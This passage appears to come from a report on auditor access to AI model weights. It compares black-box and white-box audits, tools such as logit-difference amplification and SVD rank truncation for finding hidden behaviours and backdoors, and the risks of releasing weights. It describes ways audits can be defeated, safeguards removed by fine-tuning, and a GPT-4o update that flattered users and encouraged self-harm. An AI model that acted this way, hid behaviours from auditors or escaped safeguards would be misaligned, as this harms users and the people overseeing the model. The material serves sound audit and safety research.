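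| Kind of use | Needs the weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | Not counted |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly | 67% |
| Examining the model's internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compressing the model | Yes | 27% |
| Other modifications | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Yes | 8% |
| Combining models | Yes | 8% |
| Testing hardware | Yes | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things. Decomposing weights would count as examination, and adding weight differences would count as combination.

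All 129 closed-model papers in the main sample involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. Because OpenAI allowed some fine-tuning, Miller and colleagues searched for examples and found eight more papers. The contrast with open models is partly due to the sample leaving out papers that only prompted an open model. The shares therefore do not show how often researchers who have the weights use them. The papers also date from 2019 to 2024, before most of the methods in the table above existed.

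What can be done through an API depends on what the developer offers. In June 2025, users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service could choose between three training methods and set the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. They could see the loss and accuracy during training, but nothing inside the model. This is enough access to train a model on a few correct answers and see whether its scores jump, but limited-parameter fine-tuning also needs control over which parameters change. During the study, OpenAI also halved the largest training file it accepted, from 1 GB to 512 MB. Changes like this can leave researchers unable to repeat an experiment.

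Researchers can still learn a lot from text alone. Miller and colleagues describe a study that measured closed models' confidence in their answers by prompting them repeatedly and comparing the results. This method did not do significantly worse than methods with full access to a model's internals, although the researchers said that access to the logits would have eased some of their difficulties.

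### Do audits need more than black-box access?

Casper and colleagues argued in January 2024 that a rigorous audit requires more than sending prompts and reading answers, which was mainly how outsiders had audited the leading closed models until then. A tester can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so prompting can find failures but cannot rule them out. The choice of prompts also reflects what the tester expects to find. A developer who knows the prompts can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain its answers does not solve the problem, because its explanations may not match how it reached them.

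With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, instead of guessing them. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Studying the model's internals may also help a developer correct the cause of a failure. Without that information, the developer can do little more than train the model on the prompts that exposed the failure.

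Casper and colleagues also hope that white-box methods can provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. They give the example of an auditor who suspects a model tailors its answers to the user's politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently.

This reassuring result may be rare. A model that predicts text well is likely to represent a user's politics, because politics affects what people write next. If the classifier succeeds, the auditor learns only that the model has the information. A model can have information without using it in the way the auditor fears, as Dahiya and Blondin's experiment with repeated names showed.

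*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits should have at least black-box access. This access gives auditors concrete evidence about a particular system, works whatever is inside the system, and carries less risk than stronger access. The results also reflect how the system behaves in practice. The paper does not contradict Casper and colleagues, since it leaves open when an audit needs more access.

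The two papers differ on how important it is to test the product as users encounter it. Many services put filters around the model, and a black-box test covers both together. This helps estimate what users will see, but an auditor who receives a refusal cannot tell whether it came from the model or a filter, and so cannot tell what would happen if the filter failed.

AuditBench's results somewhat weaken the case for white-box access. The best prompting tools found more hidden behaviours than the white-box tools did, and on document-trained models the prompting tools came close to SVD rank truncation and adversarial decoding. White-box access is only as useful as the tools auditors have, and so far those tools have shown at best a modest advantage in finding hidden behaviour.

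Another objection is the hardware these methods need. Most of the open models in the CSET study had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and a researcher can run a model of that size on one graphics processor or a small cluster. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 GB of memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 2,000 GB, and an auditor who wanted to amplify logit differences would have to run two of them at once. Subtracting weights and computing an SVD is easier, because a program can process one matrix at a time. Parameter decomposition is much harder, and Bushnaq and colleagues needed an extra network eight times the size of their tiny model.

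Developers also have reasons to refuse. If the weights leaked, competitors would get the company's main asset and other people could misuse the model. Miller and colleagues add that concerns about revenue and competition encourage companies to keep their APIs limited. Some companies have also argued that outsiders do not need more access. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, and they call this claim unsubstantiated.

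The paper concludes that auditors should state what access they had, because readers cannot interpret a result without knowing this, and that an audit that calls for more scrutiny should come with more access. Auditors who reported that a model "passed" would then have to say whether they had only questioned it or had also compared its weights with those of an earlier version.

### Running the tools on the developer's machines

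For most of the methods in the table, an auditor only needs to run a program that uses the weights and returns the result. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access, meaning that auditors can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

Logit-difference amplification would suit this arrangement well. The auditor would choose the prompts and the value of α, and the developer's server could run both versions of the model and return only the amplified text, without showing the logits. The server could also apply SVD rank truncation and let the auditor question the resulting model. The developer would still have to restrict access to this service, because an amplified model may give harmful answers much more readily than the public one.

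A general service that accepts any analysis is harder to design, because its outputs can reveal the weights. For example, if the service returns the inputs and outputs of the matrix diag(3, 1), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give (3, 0) and (0, 1), which are the matrix's two columns. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably be safe. A rule against sharing weights would therefore block some harmless requests and allow some risky ones. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having somebody else decide.

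They describe another arrangement in which auditors receive a mock version of the model and data, develop their tests on it, and then submit them to be run on the real model and data. This should work for a fixed calculation such as an SVD, but it would work less well for parameter decomposition, because settings tuned on a mock model might fail on the real one.

Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, on computers that block copying. Other industries already allow similar access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors see confidential accounts under non-disclosure agreements, and US law requires them to avoid conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues argue that similar rules could make auditors no more likely to leak secrets than a company's own staff, whom competitors regularly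 try to hire. They are less sure that a developer could enforce such rules on outsiders without new laws.

Auditors who submit code remotely also have to trust that the developer ran it on the right models. They could check this in part by setting α to 0, which should give the same kinds of answers as the public model, apart from the effects of any filters. This would confirm which later model was used, but not which reference model. A developer could supply a reference model that already had the behaviour being audited, and the difference between the two models would then not reveal it.

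Access to the current weights does not guarantee access to earlier ones. Casper and colleagues classify information about how a developer built a model separately, as outside-the-box access. One of their examples is giving auditors both the old and new weights when a developer says it has fixed a flaw. An agreement that places outside evaluators inside a company could grant full access to the finished model and still rule out every method in the table that needs two versions. To allow these methods, the agreement would have to name the checkpoints that evaluators can use, such as the pretrained model and the versions before and after preference training. Evaluators would also need permission to train models for Khilar's search for backdoor triggers, which requires several harmless fine-tunes of the same model, and for TRACE, which requires both harmful and harmless ones.

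### What releasing the weights risks

Publishing the weights would give auditors the access they need, but it would give everyone else the same access. Anyone who can amplify a trait to study it can also amplify a harmful trait or weaken a safeguard.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, explain why the risks of open-weight models are difficult to manage. The developer of a closed model can filter its inputs and outputs, watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the filters, and the developer cannot see what they do. Training a model to refuse harmful requests offers limited protection, because enough further training can undo any model's safeguards. Defences against such tampering can only make it take more work.

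A developer also can't take back a model's weights once it has released them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then returned to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

Open models often pass through several organisations that modify and redistribute them, and any of these could add a backdoor. The auditing methods are therefore more necessary for open models. They are also easier to apply, because the original weights are usually available for comparison.

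NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommends judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technologies. Closed models can also be tampered with. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service, without having the weights. But a developer can monitor such a service or shut it down.

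Releasing weights also has benefits. Research on weight differences and decomposition has relied almost entirely on open models, and the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable ones. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so outsiders can test these methods on fairly recent systems.

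Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that can survive a release of the weights, because there is little to amplify if the model never learned the material. Some studies found that filtering the data greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering seems less effective against simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Researchers have already amplified both in small open models, so filtering offers the least protection where amplification is known to work.

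Developers can also give the weights to vetted researchers but not to the public, or release a model in stages, as NTIA notes. Researchers with early access could amplify the model's weight differences and retrain it lightly to find out which behaviours others might bring out, before the developer decides whether to publish the weights.
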